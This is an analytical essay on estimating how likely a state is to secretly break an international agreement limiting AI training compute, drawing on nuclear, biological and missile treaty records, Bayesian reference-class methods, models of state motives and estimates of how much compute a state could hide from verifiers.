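The rate of cheating also depends on which states stay out. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted nuclear weapons, never joined the NPT, and built them without violating it. If all three had been pressured into joining and had built weapons anyway, ten of the 43 members with reactors would have cheated, or 23% instead of 17.5%. The NPT's rate is lower because the likeliest violators could stay out. An AI agreement that could work only if every leading power joined would lack that advantage.

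Some deep agreements hold. The INF Treaty led to the destruction of 2,692 missiles, and Russia eventually cheated on it. But the first START treaty cut the warheads on long-range missiles and bombers by nearly half, and neither side has credibly accused the other of serious secret violations. Chayes and Chayes could cite START as a promise kept despite real sacrifice. Downs and his co-authors could reply that it included intrusive inspections, as they would prescribe, and that by 1991 neither government wanted so many warheads. Podvig and Woolf lean towards the latter explanation, since most experts think relations between the two countries improved before the treaties.

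Signing a treaty can also help a state hide a secret program. Iraq and Libya were NPT members when they started theirs, and membership made it easier to buy civilian nuclear technology and appear harmless. State A's signature therefore lowers the prior if State A was free to refuse and had little use for the training it gave up. It lowers the prior much less if State A signed under pressure or stood to gain chips and goodwill by joining.

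## Which past cases resemble an AI agreement, and what can so few show?

State A can be grouped with all members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 3.7% of which cheated at some point, or only with members that have reactors, 17.5% of which did. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference class problem.

The English logician John Venn described the reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) with an invented example. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with consumption. Both statements can be true, and together they don't settle whether an Englishman with consumption should go.

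Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, proposed in 1949 that people should use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. That works for life insurers, who have records of millions of deaths. For State A, the narrowest class is states with a chip industry that signed a limit on AI training, which has no past members. An analyst must therefore widen the class, either to great-power rivals that signed limits on other technologies or to states with a chip industry that signed no such limit. Reichenbach's rule gives no reason to prefer either.

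Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of the reference class problem, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. An analyst who treats 10% as a degree of belief still needs a reason to hold 10% and not 40%. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise locates the difficulty in deciding which objective facts should constrain a person's beliefs.

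Statistics can help a little. A University of Kent blog post describes a proposal that the legal scholar Edward Cheng made in 2009, to let a standard formula, Akaike's information criterion, choose between classes. The formula rewards a grouping for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra rate it needs, and the lowest score wins:

score = 2 × (number of rates) − 2 × (log-likelihood of the data)

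Of the 187 Non-Proliferation Treaty members that had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, 36 were on the test-ban treaty's list of states with reactors. Three of those 36 cheated (8.3%), as did four of the other 151 (2.6%). On the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, a single cheating rate scores 61.7 and separate rates for the two groups score 61.6, which is almost the same. Seven cases of cheating are too few for the criterion to show whether reactors matter.

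*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) offers more hope to people who make many predictions at once, since they can check their figures across many overlapping groups. Its argument doesn't extend to a verifier who has only one case to judge, State A.

### Four candidate classes

Without a rule, an analyst has to argue from how closely past cases resemble an agreement that limits AI training. The table makes this comparison for four classes of cases. The entries are rough judgments, and the first row is the most open to dispute.

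| | Nuclear non-proliferation | Biological weapons | US–Russian missile treaties | Export controls on chips | Limit on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the prize | Large | Limited | Modest: more missiles among many | Large for the buyer | Disputed, possibly decisive |
| Visibility | Mixed | Very low | High | Low | High for large sites, low for small ones |
| Civilian use of the same equipment | Yes, in one industry | Yes, in many | Little | Nearly total | Nearly total |
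| Capable states | About 40 | Dozens | Two | Most states with money | Few can make the chips, more can buy them |
| Speed of payoff | Months to years | Months to years | Years | Weeks | Hours to months |
| Verification | Strong at declared sites | None | Strong | Customs and company checks | Not yet built |

Most writers on AI agreements start from the first column. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this literature and finds that many proposals treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips and nuclear material are both expensive and countable, and that both come from a few suppliers. But nuclear material gives off radiation that detectors at a border can pick up, the paper notes, and chips do not.

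But all these points concern how easily a verifier could catch a cheat, so they belong mostly in the detection probability. An analyst who gives the nuclear record extra weight because chips resemble uranium is using a similarity in how easily cheating can be detected to judge how likely cheating is.

Two details in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* are more useful for the prior. The first is that in about 50 years, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared plant under the treaty's standard safeguards. The states that cheated by making nuclear material built separate, secret plants, which suggests that nearly all the risk in an AI agreement would lie with undeclared clusters like State A's. The second is that inspectors visit declared plants every one, three or twelve months because turning the material there into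 a bomb takes about that long, but State A's cluster could exceed the strictest proposed training ceiling in 14 hours.

Biological weapons are a closer match for AI in how much civilian use the technology has. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, sort technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on the technology's physical appearance, how it is developed and deployed, and how fast its owner can convert it. The second is how widely armies and the economy use it, because inspectors of a common technology will see many unrelated secrets. Modern biotechnology is widely used, and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Daley (2026), *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or a germ weapon. The factory around it may also hold trade secrets unrelated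 to weapons.

The Soviet biological program also suggests that how much a state would gain from cheating is an imperfect guide to whether it will cheat. Germ weapons were less valuable to the Soviet Union than its nuclear missiles, but it still built an enormous secret program, presumably helped by the absence of inspectors.

The missile treaties are the closest match in terms of who signs. An AI agreement whose main parties were the United States and China would also be a bargain between two rivals with large intelligence services. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), examined 33 treaties and found ten clauses that protect spying by satellite and similar means, and seven that ban hiding things from it. All seventeen were in treaties between two parties. The technology is a poor match, because a state has to test a new missile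 in flight, where foreign radars can follow it, but can test an AI model indoors.

Export controls cover the same chips as an AI agreement would, but they involve a different kind of wrongdoing, because the state that receives smuggled chips usually never promised to do without them. The exporting governments have made a promise of sorts, but even they mostly coordinate through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists. Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips past American rules, which is good evidence about State A's opportunity to hide a cluster but not about whether it would break its word.

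### Which way the differences push

Daley places large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology because they are big industrial sites that draw a lot of power, but the same site may serve research, commercial products and spies. He calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic" because some nuclear treaties rested partly on both sides accepting that neither could safely get ahead, whereas a lead in AI might become a lasting monopoly. If leaders believe that, none of the four classes contains a comparable temptation to cheat, and the prior should be higher than the rate in any of them.

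Speed also makes cheating more likely. Daley writes that a verifier who detects a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model gets "information, not a warning". A state that expects to finish before anyone can react has less to fear from being caught. Verification will also be weak at first. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Until then, fear of getting caught would deter fewer states, and some that would otherwise comply might cheat because they expect others to.

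Civilian use can raise or lower the prior. It makes a hidden cluster less expensive, because the equipment can be resold, and easier to explain innocently. But it also means a state that keeps the agreement loses less, since it can go on using and selling AI below the limit. The size and power demand of a large site lower the prior because they make detection more likely. A modest agreement also lowers it. Daley's example requires states to declare large training runs and accept monitoring but doesn't cap the runs, and a state gives up much less by announcing a run than by cancelling it.

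The chance that at least one state is cheating is lower when few states have the means, but the chance that State A is cheating is no lower, because State A is one of those few.

Another consideration that pushes downwards comes from the treaties that states never signed. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies. They found almost no arms control agreements where the technology is in wide use and its military and civilian uses look alike, as with drones and cyber weapons. Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. In 1967, when American intelligence could easily tell a scientific satellite from an armed one, the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and did not require inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989,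 even as the superpowers agreed on elaborate inspections for missiles.

By these criteria AI looks much more like a satellite of the 1980s than like a missile. The technologies most similar to AI therefore have hardly any record of cheating, because hardly any treaties have covered them. But a prior for State A assumes that the agreement exists, so its negotiators would have had to solve, or at least reduce, the problem that sank the talks on satellites. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, found that the most durable verification systems arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating. An AI agreement signed in those circumstances, rather than in haste or for show, would probably have better inspections and more committed members than AI's technical features alone would suggest.

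### What a handful of cases can show

Suppose the analyst has chosen a class, and k of its n members cheated. Using k/n as the prior is unreliable when n is small. If none of ten members cheated, the prior would be zero, and nothing inspectors found could raise it.

The usual remedy treats the class's true rate as unknown. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the count. Bayes' rule then gives an expected rate of:

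(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the share the analyst would get by adding one imaginary cheat and one imaginary honest member to the real cases. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, preferred a starting assumption that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. He wanted the result to be the same whether the analyst worked in probabilities or in odds. His rule adds half a cheat and half an honest member:

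(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

The next table applies both rules to two invented counts and three real ones. In the missile row, each case is one country's membership of one of the three treaties with inspections (INF, START and New START). The biological row covers the five recognised nuclear powers, all of which eventually joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The last column gives the 95% credible interval, which is the range that contains the true rate with 95% probability on Laplace's assumption.

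| Class | Cheated | k/n | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 0 in 10 | 0% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 0.2% to 28.5% |
| Invented | 2 in 10 | 20% | 25% | 22.7% | 6% to 52% |
| Missile treaties | 1 in 6 | 16.7% | 25% | 21.4% | 4% to 58% |
| Biological weapons, great powers | 1 in 5 | 20% | 28.6% | 25% | 4% to 64% |
| NPT members with reactors | 7 in 40 | 17.5% | 19% | 18.3% | 9% to 32% |

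With no cheats among ten members, one rule's estimate is nearly twice the other's, so the starting assumption affects the result about as much as the data do. With 40 members, the rules almost agree. The intervals for the three real classes overlap so much that the counts can't show whether states cheat more on germ weapons than on missiles.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formulas treat each case as independent and the six missile memberships belong to only two governments. If we count governments instead, one of the two cheated, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 50% with an interval from 9% to 91%. The biological row has a similar problem. Moscow is the cheat in both classes, so much of the apparent evidence about great powers is about Moscow alone.

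For a decision about State A alone, the analyst needs only the expected rate for Bayes' rule, so the width of the interval doesn't matter. The width does show how far two careful people can differ without either misreading the record, and how much one new case would change the estimate. If a seventh missile membership turned out to involve cheating, Laplace's estimate would rise from 25% to 33%. An eighth cheat among the nuclear cases, bringing that class to 41, would raise the estimate only from 19% to 21%.

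### Mixing the classes

An analyst who can't choose between classes can use several. Give each class a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and take the average of the rates:

prior = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Each weight is roughly the probability that State A will behave like a typical member of that class.

To make the rates comparable, the mixture below uses the share of party-years in which a secret program was running, not the share of members that ever cheated. For NPT members with reactors, that share was 5%. The three missile treaties were in force for about 122 party-years, and Russia was working on its forbidden missile for roughly 14 of them, or 11%.

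For the great powers under the Biological Weapons Convention, the answer depends on whom the analyst believes. The Soviet program that Yeltsin admitted to ran for 17 of about 240 party-years, or 7%. If Washington is right that Russia never gave the program up, the figure is about 51 party-years, or 21%. (A two-year window adds up to two percentage points to each rate, for programs that start during it. The table below leaves them out.)

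| Weights: nuclear / missile / biological / export controls | Biological rate | Prior for State A |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 10 / 0 | 21% | 7.8% |
| 20 / 60 / 20 / 0 | 21% | 11.8% |
| Equal thirds, no export controls | 21% | 12.3% |
| Equal thirds, no export controls | 7% | 7.7% |
| 10 / 20 / 70 / 0 | 21% | 17.4% |
| 30 / 30 / 30 / 10 | 21% | 21.1% |

Without export controls, large changes in the weights given to past cases move the prior between about 8% and 17%. After a search that had a 90% chance of detecting a program but found none, the range falls to 0.8% to 2.1%. The dispute over Russia's biological program matters about as much as the choice between equal weights and mostly nuclear ones. Analysts might do better to settle such factual disputes before arguing over weights.

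The last row, broad export controls, should get a weight of zero or close to it. Somebody evades any such control nearly every year, so the class has a rate close to 100%, and a weight of only 10% adds about ten points to the prior. In general, moving a share of weight from one class to another changes the prior by that share times the difference between their rates. Classes with extreme rates therefore need the best justification, and export controls have a weak one because smugglers do most of the evading. The smuggling can count later as evidence of opportunity.

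Pooling the three treaty classes gives about 150 party-years of cheating out of roughly 2,060, or 7.3%. This calculation still weights the classes. The nuclear class gets 82% of the weight because it has the most members, which has nothing to do with how closely it resembles an AI agreement.

A weighted average of the rates from past cases always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If states are more tempted to cheat on an AI agreement than they were in any past case, the averages above are too low whatever weights are used.

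### Is AI too new for any of this?

Some writers reject any use of past agreements as a guide to one on AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and concludes that AI is the worst case for cooperation on all eight. It argues that nobody can restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, because they are the same technology. An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability.

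The point about military use is right, but it doesn't apply to most of the draft agreements. They limit the amount of computing whatever its purpose, so an inspector doesn't have to decide whether a model is a weapon. The broader objection, that AI differs from every past case in several ways at once, is stronger because counting past cases can't show how those differences combine. It would be a mistake to treat the rate from any of the four classes as State A's.

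An analyst who rejects every reference class still ends up relying on one, though. In discussing China's interest in AI agreements, the same think tank's essay cites Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet nuclear arms control as earlier examples of the same dynamic. Those two cases are a reference class, chosen because both countries cheated. Someone who says no great power would risk getting caught is also relying on a class, probably START.

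A 50% prior is not a neutral fallback either. With no past cases, Laplace's and Jeffreys's rules both give a probability of one half, whether the hidden cluster in question is at least 50,000 H100-equivalents or at least 1,000. Both answers can be right only if there is no chance of a hidden cluster between those sizes.

This reply shows that everyone relies on a reference class and should state it, but not that the stated class is a good one. A weak analogy may persuade people more than it should when it is expressed as a precise number. An analyst can also reason directly about State A's motives and means, without a list of treaties, though any claim about what leaders usually do is a generalisation from past leaders.

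The record is best used as a starting point, with any departure from it defended by argument. Moving from the equal mixture of 12.3% to 80% requires defending reasons that together multiply the odds by nearly 30, while moving to 1% requires reasons that divide them by about 14. The case for 80% would depend largely on how much State A's leaders believe they could gain from a hidden program, which a count of broken treaties can't measure.

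## How can a state's motive to hide AI training be judged?

Leaders have a motive to cheat when they expect to come out ahead. In the simplest model of the choice, they cheat if the expected gain from success is larger than the cost plus the expected penalty:

s × G > C + d × L

Here s is the probability that the program succeeds, and G is how much more the state would gain from success than from keeping the agreement. C is the cost of building, running and hiding the program. L is what the state would lose if other members caught it, for example through sanctions or an attack, and d is the probability of detection. All five numbers are the leaders' own estimates, so if inspectors are better at detection than the leaders realise, that extra ability does not weaken their motive.

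Suppose State A's cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents costs $4 billion and has a 30% chance of success. Suppose also that the state has a 90% chance of being detected and would lose $100 billion if it were. These figures are invented. The cost plus the expected penalty is $94 billion.

| Gain if the program succeeds | Expected gain | Cost plus expected penalty | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
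| $50 billion | $15 billion | $94 billion | No |
| $300 billion | $90 billion | $94 billion | Not quite |
| $400 billion | $120 billion | $94 billion | Yes |
| $2 trillion | $600 billion | $94 billion | Yes, easily |

Cheating pays once the gain exceeds $94 billion divided by 0.3, or about $313 billion. The price of the chips barely affects this threshold, because nearly all of the $94 billion is the expected penalty.

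The verifier doesn't know what gain State A's leaders expect, so it can only assign probabilities to possible gains. Suppose it gives 60% to a gain of $50 billion, 30% to $300 billion and 10% to $2 trillion. The probability that cheating is profitable is then 10%. But if State A's leaders expect the other members to impose the penalty only half the time, the break-even gain drops to about $163 billion, and the probability that cheating is profitable rises to 40%. Officials in real governments disagree and seldom do this calculation, so a verifier should expect the motive to strengthen gradually as the gain passes the break-even point.

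Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give a more careful version, in which one state may arm and another may monitor it. The penalty for cheating is losing whatever the other state was giving in return for compliance. The cheating state loses this reward if the monitors detect the program, and also if the program succeeds, because Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone can see a new weapon at once. With State A's numbers, the chance of losing the reward is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 93%. A hidden AI model may differ, because a state could use one for espionage or weapons design without anyone noticing.

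### Advantage, insurance and keeping an option open

The gain G can come from at least three motives, and a verifier should look for different evidence of each.

A state may want an advantage over its rivals, such as better weapons, better cyberattacks or a lasting lead in AI. This motive depends on what the leaders think AI can do and on how far ahead a hidden program would put them.

A state may also cheat as insurance against a rival it suspects of cheating. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, warns that governments who fear a rival's secret program will be tempted to start one first. In the model, the gain from insurance is the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the probability that the rival is cheating. If State A's leaders think a rival's program would cost them $2 trillion, and the other figures stay the same,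 cheating is worthwhile once they consider the rival more than about 16% likely to cheat. Two governments that would both rather comply, and have no desire to dominate anyone, can therefore still decide to cheat if each assigns a high enough prior probability to the other's cheating.

In a 2022 study of nuclear weapons programs from 1968 to 2010, Kaplow found that members of the nonproliferation regime were more likely to pursue the bomb when there had been more violations in recent years. His explanation is that each member is willing to comply only while others do, and uses the regime's record to judge whether they will. The discovery of a secret AI training program anywhere should therefore raise the prior for State A a little, even if State A had nothing to do with it.

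Finally, a state may only want to keep the option of training AI later, in case the agreement collapses. It can store chips, keep a team of engineers together, or do research just inside the rules. These steps cost little and are easier to excuse than a secret training run. Iraq did something similar after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Coe and Vaynman, it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept people with the skills to rebuild them, and planned to resume the programs once sanctions ended.

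An agreement can give a state less reason to hide chips by letting it keep a reserve legally. Under Plan A, as Forethought describes it, countries keep some chips in "cold storage", in proportion to what they held before the deal.

### How much could a small hidden project gain?

The most detailed dispute about the size of the gain concerns Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Plan A aims to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal, according to the introduction to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*.

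Plan A argues that a covert project would be too small to gain much. In an online reply to a reader, one author explained that the scenario's secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those are used for AI research and development. The secret project therefore has about one chip for every 200 in open research. It can copy ideas from outside but not chips, and Plan A deliberately gets most of its progress from adding chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, argues in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

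One reader of this argument asked why a secret project would need more than ten years when the pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. The authors again point to the shortage of chips, an answer that depends on their claim that progress needs chips more than ideas. Another reader expected researchers to discover, and probably publish, an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If that happened, 500,000 chips would be plenty. A defender of the plan replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing. Nobody in the exchange offered data to settle the matter.

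A small project is also worth more where legal computing is scarce. When a reader proposed destroying the chip factories and much of the existing stock, one of the scenario's authors objected that 100,000 hidden chips might then matter a great deal, although they would give little advantage under Plan A. The reader had three answers:

- Governments willing to destroy their own chip factories would probably be too afraid of AI to cheat.
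- The hidden chips would mostly break after about five years, with no new ones to replace them.
- Under Plan A, a cheat with the smartest AI would find huge data centers and millions of robots to take over, but a world without them would offer much less.

One person argued that if both governments think AI is very dangerous, they will agree on a lower limit on AI training, but each can still gain an edge by secretly exceeding it. A reader replied that countries sometimes keep their word anyway.

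Coe and Vaynman's model supports the claim about scarcity. They point out that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons change the balance of power far more when nobody else has any. State A's cluster shows how large the difference can be. Over two years, it could perform roughly 1,300 times the computation that the strictest draft ceiling allows, but only 1.3 times what the loosest allows. The same hidden chips could thus put State A far ahead of every law-abiding country or give it almost nothing, depending on the treaty. (The multiple overstates the military value, since a model trained with 1,300 times more computation is not 1,300 times more useful.)

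A generous limit on computing weakens the motive for a hidden cluster like State A's but strengthens the motive for secretly misusing declared data centers. Forethought's critique points out that the legal stock of chips under Plan A would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The scenario itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. From this, Forethought calculates that a process lasting a year at the start would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A state could also immediately adopt the published algorithms that the agreement had banned.

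The agreement's start date also matters. With the same chips, a hidden project has much less left to do if the agreement starts when AI systems are already close to automating their own development than if it starts several years earlier.

### What the agreement offers and threatens

Members also compare cheating with what they would get by complying. In the figures Forethought takes from the scenario, the United States has 80% of the world's AI computing before the deal, China has 8% and everyone else has 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%. With its larger share, China would have a lot to lose by getting caught. The United States would have given up most of its lead, and an American government that regretted this might see more to gain from a secret program than a Chinese government would. But total computing would have grown enormously by then, so both countries would still have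 far more than they started with.

Plan A's penalty for cheating is severe in theory. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, where the United States could destroy them. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending encrypted permission.

Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. Destroying a rival's data centers would lead to the loss of one's own. To stop the rival from rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would mean destroying most of the physical economy in the scenario. The cheat might already have copied its AI model elsewhere. A president who had not signed the deal, or who was under pressure from companies with billions at stake, could easily hesitate for the few days that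 mattered. In the model, this doubt lowers both L and State A's break-even gain. A very large penalty may deter less than a moderate one that everyone expects the others to impose.

### How much do Washington and Beijing value the lead?

American institutions have been open about wanting to win the AI race. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, note that in November 2024 a commission advising Congress on China made its top recommendation a program, modelled on the wartime atomic bomb project, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The Department of Energy has repeatedly made the same comparison. The commission doesn't make policy, and racing openly doesn't imply a willingness to train in secret. Still, a Chinese verifier could reasonably take this as evidence that the US government puts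 a high value on G.

China's aims may be different. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told the same commission that American companies are racing to build the most capable AI, whatever it takes, while China is trying to spread cheap, good-enough models as widely as possible. He warned against assuming that Chinese leaders share the American fixation on having the most advanced AI. As evidence, he noted that China blocks American AI services and that, according to the US Commerce Secretary in April 2026, it had not bought any of the chips Washington had recently allowed it to import.

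Chip smuggling into China suggests strong demand for computing but is weak evidence of Beijing's own aims. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of the country's total. Chinese companies wanted these chips for business and, as Lohn notes, got them despite restrictions from both the US and Chinese governments.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the scenario, doubts that China feels threatened enough to sign such an invasive agreement. It argues that China is perhaps eight months behind in AI models but ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else, and that its leaders may not believe an eight-month gap could be decisive. A reply from the scenario's side conceded that this would weaken China's reason for a deal, but added that if China were catching up, the United States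 would have more reason to want one.

A government's reason for signing an agreement affects the prior probability that it will cheat. Leaders who think that AI is merely useful have little reason either to accept heavy inspections or to risk a secret program. Leaders who sign because they fear a rival's lead have shown that they value a lead highly, which also gives them a reason to cheat. Those who sign because they fear losing control of AI should see less gain in a hidden program, since they might lose control of that AI too. Public statements may not reveal which fear is stronger, because a government can hold both.

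### What statistics on nuclear weapons add

Political scientists have tested ideas about why states seek nuclear weapons against the records of many countries. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) proposed three explanations: states want security against a threat, groups inside the government want the weapons for their own reasons, or leaders see the weapons as a mark of national standing. Each has a plausible counterpart in AI, where the interested groups could include the army, the security services and the companies that would do the work.

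In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) built a data set that separates exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. They used hazard models to estimate the chance that a country would reach a stage in a given year if it had not already done so. Economic development, outside threats and the lack of protection from a great power were all associated with going further.

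*Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke 2006) distinguishes having a nuclear weapons program from possessing a weapon. In the 2007 article, Jo and Gartzke found that security concerns and technical capability helped explain which states started programs. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start one, although this may partly reflect which states chose to join.

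Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of studies in 2014, also report that security guarantees from allies reduce a state's incentive to build its own arsenal. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) coded each potential nuclear state for the threat it faced, its power relative to its enemies, and its protection by allies. They argue that a threatened state with neither strength nor a protector may badly want the bomb and still not get it, because an enemy can attack first. An AI agreement might provide something like an ally's guarantee by giving every member access to the best legal models, though nobody has tested whether that would reassure a state in the same way.

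These results are less reliable than they look. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan argued in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009) that the studies used doubtful data and poor measures of the motives they were meant to test. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* adds that small samples and uncertain start and end dates make it hard to identify causes. For example, a state might start a program because it faces threats, or it might face threats because others suspect it has a program.

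In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell used three methods to examine 31 variables that earlier authors had considered important in explaining which states sought nuclear weapons. Extreme bounds analysis re-estimates the effect of one variable alongside many combinations of the others, to see whether the effect holds. Cross-validation fits a model to some of the data and tests its predictions on the rest. Random forests combine many decision trees, each fitted to a random part of the data. Only a minority of the variables proved to be strong explanations, and even fewer improved predictions for cases the model had not used. There are more proposed explanations than countries that built weapons, so some will fit the past by chance.

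In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow tested whether the causes of nuclear proliferation stay the same over time by fitting models to data from a moving window of years and using them to predict proliferation in other periods. The results indicate that the causes have shifted since 1945. If a model of nuclear motives from one period is unreliable for another, its exact coefficients are no use for judging motives in AI.

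Even if a model predicted secret programs well, most of the states it flagged would not be starting one, because such programs are rare. About seven secret nuclear programs began in roughly 7,500 party-years under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A model that flagged 80% of the years in which a program started and only 5% of the others would correctly flag five or six starts and raise about 375 false alarms. A flagged state would then have about a 1.5% chance of starting a program that year, which is 16 times the average rate.

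An analyst can still learn from the studies to ask whether State A faces a serious rival, whether it has a protector, and who inside the government would benefit. The studies also give a reason to look beyond motive. A model from PNNL, an American national laboratory, predicted nuclear proliferation better with technical and social factors combined than with either alone.

### Reputation and promises

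Many people skip this kind of analysis and judge a government by its character, saying, for example, that it "always cheats". This judgment uses evidence about the state in question, but a single government has usually signed only a few comparable agreements. Moscow, for example, secretly violated one of the three missile treaties with inspections. Laplace's rule turns that record into an expected violation rate of 40% per treaty, with a 95% credible interval from 7% to 81%. The expected rate is well above the record of most states, but well below the 100% that "always" implies.

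A state's motives can also change when its government or leader does. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, found that leaders who had once taken part in a rebellion were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. If that is right, part of what looks like national character comes from the current leader, and an analyst should revise the estimate when that person leaves office. Foreign governments can also read too much into a rebel past. They may see a former rebel as aggressive and unreliable, and so be quicker to suspect that civilian technology is meant for a weapon.

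A public promise to comply is weak evidence, because honest and cheating governments both make such promises. If 99% of honest governments and 95% of cheating ones would make one, the promise lowers a 10% prior probability of cheating only to 9.6%. A promise is better evidence when the state gives something up to make it, such as chips it could have kept.

The 2015 understanding between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping shows how hard it is to tell, even afterwards, whether a state kept a promise. Lohn remembers the hope that China would stop hacking foreign companies for commercial gain, and says there is less optimism now about any such restraint. China later stole the credit records of about half of all Americans and broke into American infrastructure. But Lohn is unsure whether the understanding covered such operations, so they don't prove that Xi broke his word.

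Refusing inspections is often a misleading sign that a state is hiding AI training, because the state may be protecting other secrets. Coe and Vaynman found that Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because they might have exposed its military weaknesses. If 90% of cheating states would obstruct inspectors, but so would 60% of honest states with other secrets to protect, obstruction raises a 10% prior probability of cheating to only 14%.

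In the years before 2003, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq had previously hidden weapons programs and presumed that it was doing so again. They were right about Saddam's long-term aim, since he intended to restart the programs after sanctions ended, but the active programs they inferred from it did not exist.

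## How much AI compute could a state keep hidden?

The size of any hidden program in State A depends on the chips, electricity, buildings and skilled people the state can get and keep out of the verifier's records, however much its leaders want the program.

### Which resource runs out first?

At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, State A's cluster would need about 65 MW of electricity, or about 570 gigawatt-hours over a year of continuous running, plus whatever the cooling took. A large state could supply that much and might not need the public grid, since, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. If performance per watt keeps growing at its recent rate, a cluster with the same computing capacity built from chips four years newer than the H100 would draw only about 10 MW.

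Space is even less of a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents would occupy roughly 2,000 square metres. At that density, State A's cluster would cover 10,000 square metres, less than one and a half football pitches.

Money isn't the limit either. In the largest smuggling case that Epoch AI lists, servers equivalent to about 141,000 H100s had a list value of $2.5 billion, or nearly $18,000 per H100-equivalent. State A's 50,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $900 million at that price, and up to twice as much on the black market.

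A state's supply of skilled people is harder to assess. A state that already has AI companies can reassign their engineers, while a state without any may own chips that nobody there can use well. But the need for staff limits a program's secrecy more than its size, because everyone who knows about the program could reveal it. Suppose 500 people know, and each has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it in any year. If they act independently, the chance that the secret lasts two years is 0.999^1000, or 37%. With 100 people, it is 82%.

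These figures are invented, and it is doubtful that each person's chance of exposing a program is independent of everyone else's. The Soviet biological program employed tens of thousands of people. If each had independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it, somebody would have done so within weeks. Presumably, the same fear of the security services kept nearly everyone quiet. A verifier should therefore be slow to conclude that a program can't exist because too many people would have to know.

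The number of chips State A can get and hide is the main limit on the size of its program. A government can order a power station or a warehouse from its own builders, but most states must get their chips from a few foreign suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, that three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

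### Counting chips by subtraction

A verifier can't count hidden chips directly, but can estimate how many there might be:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips located − chips lost

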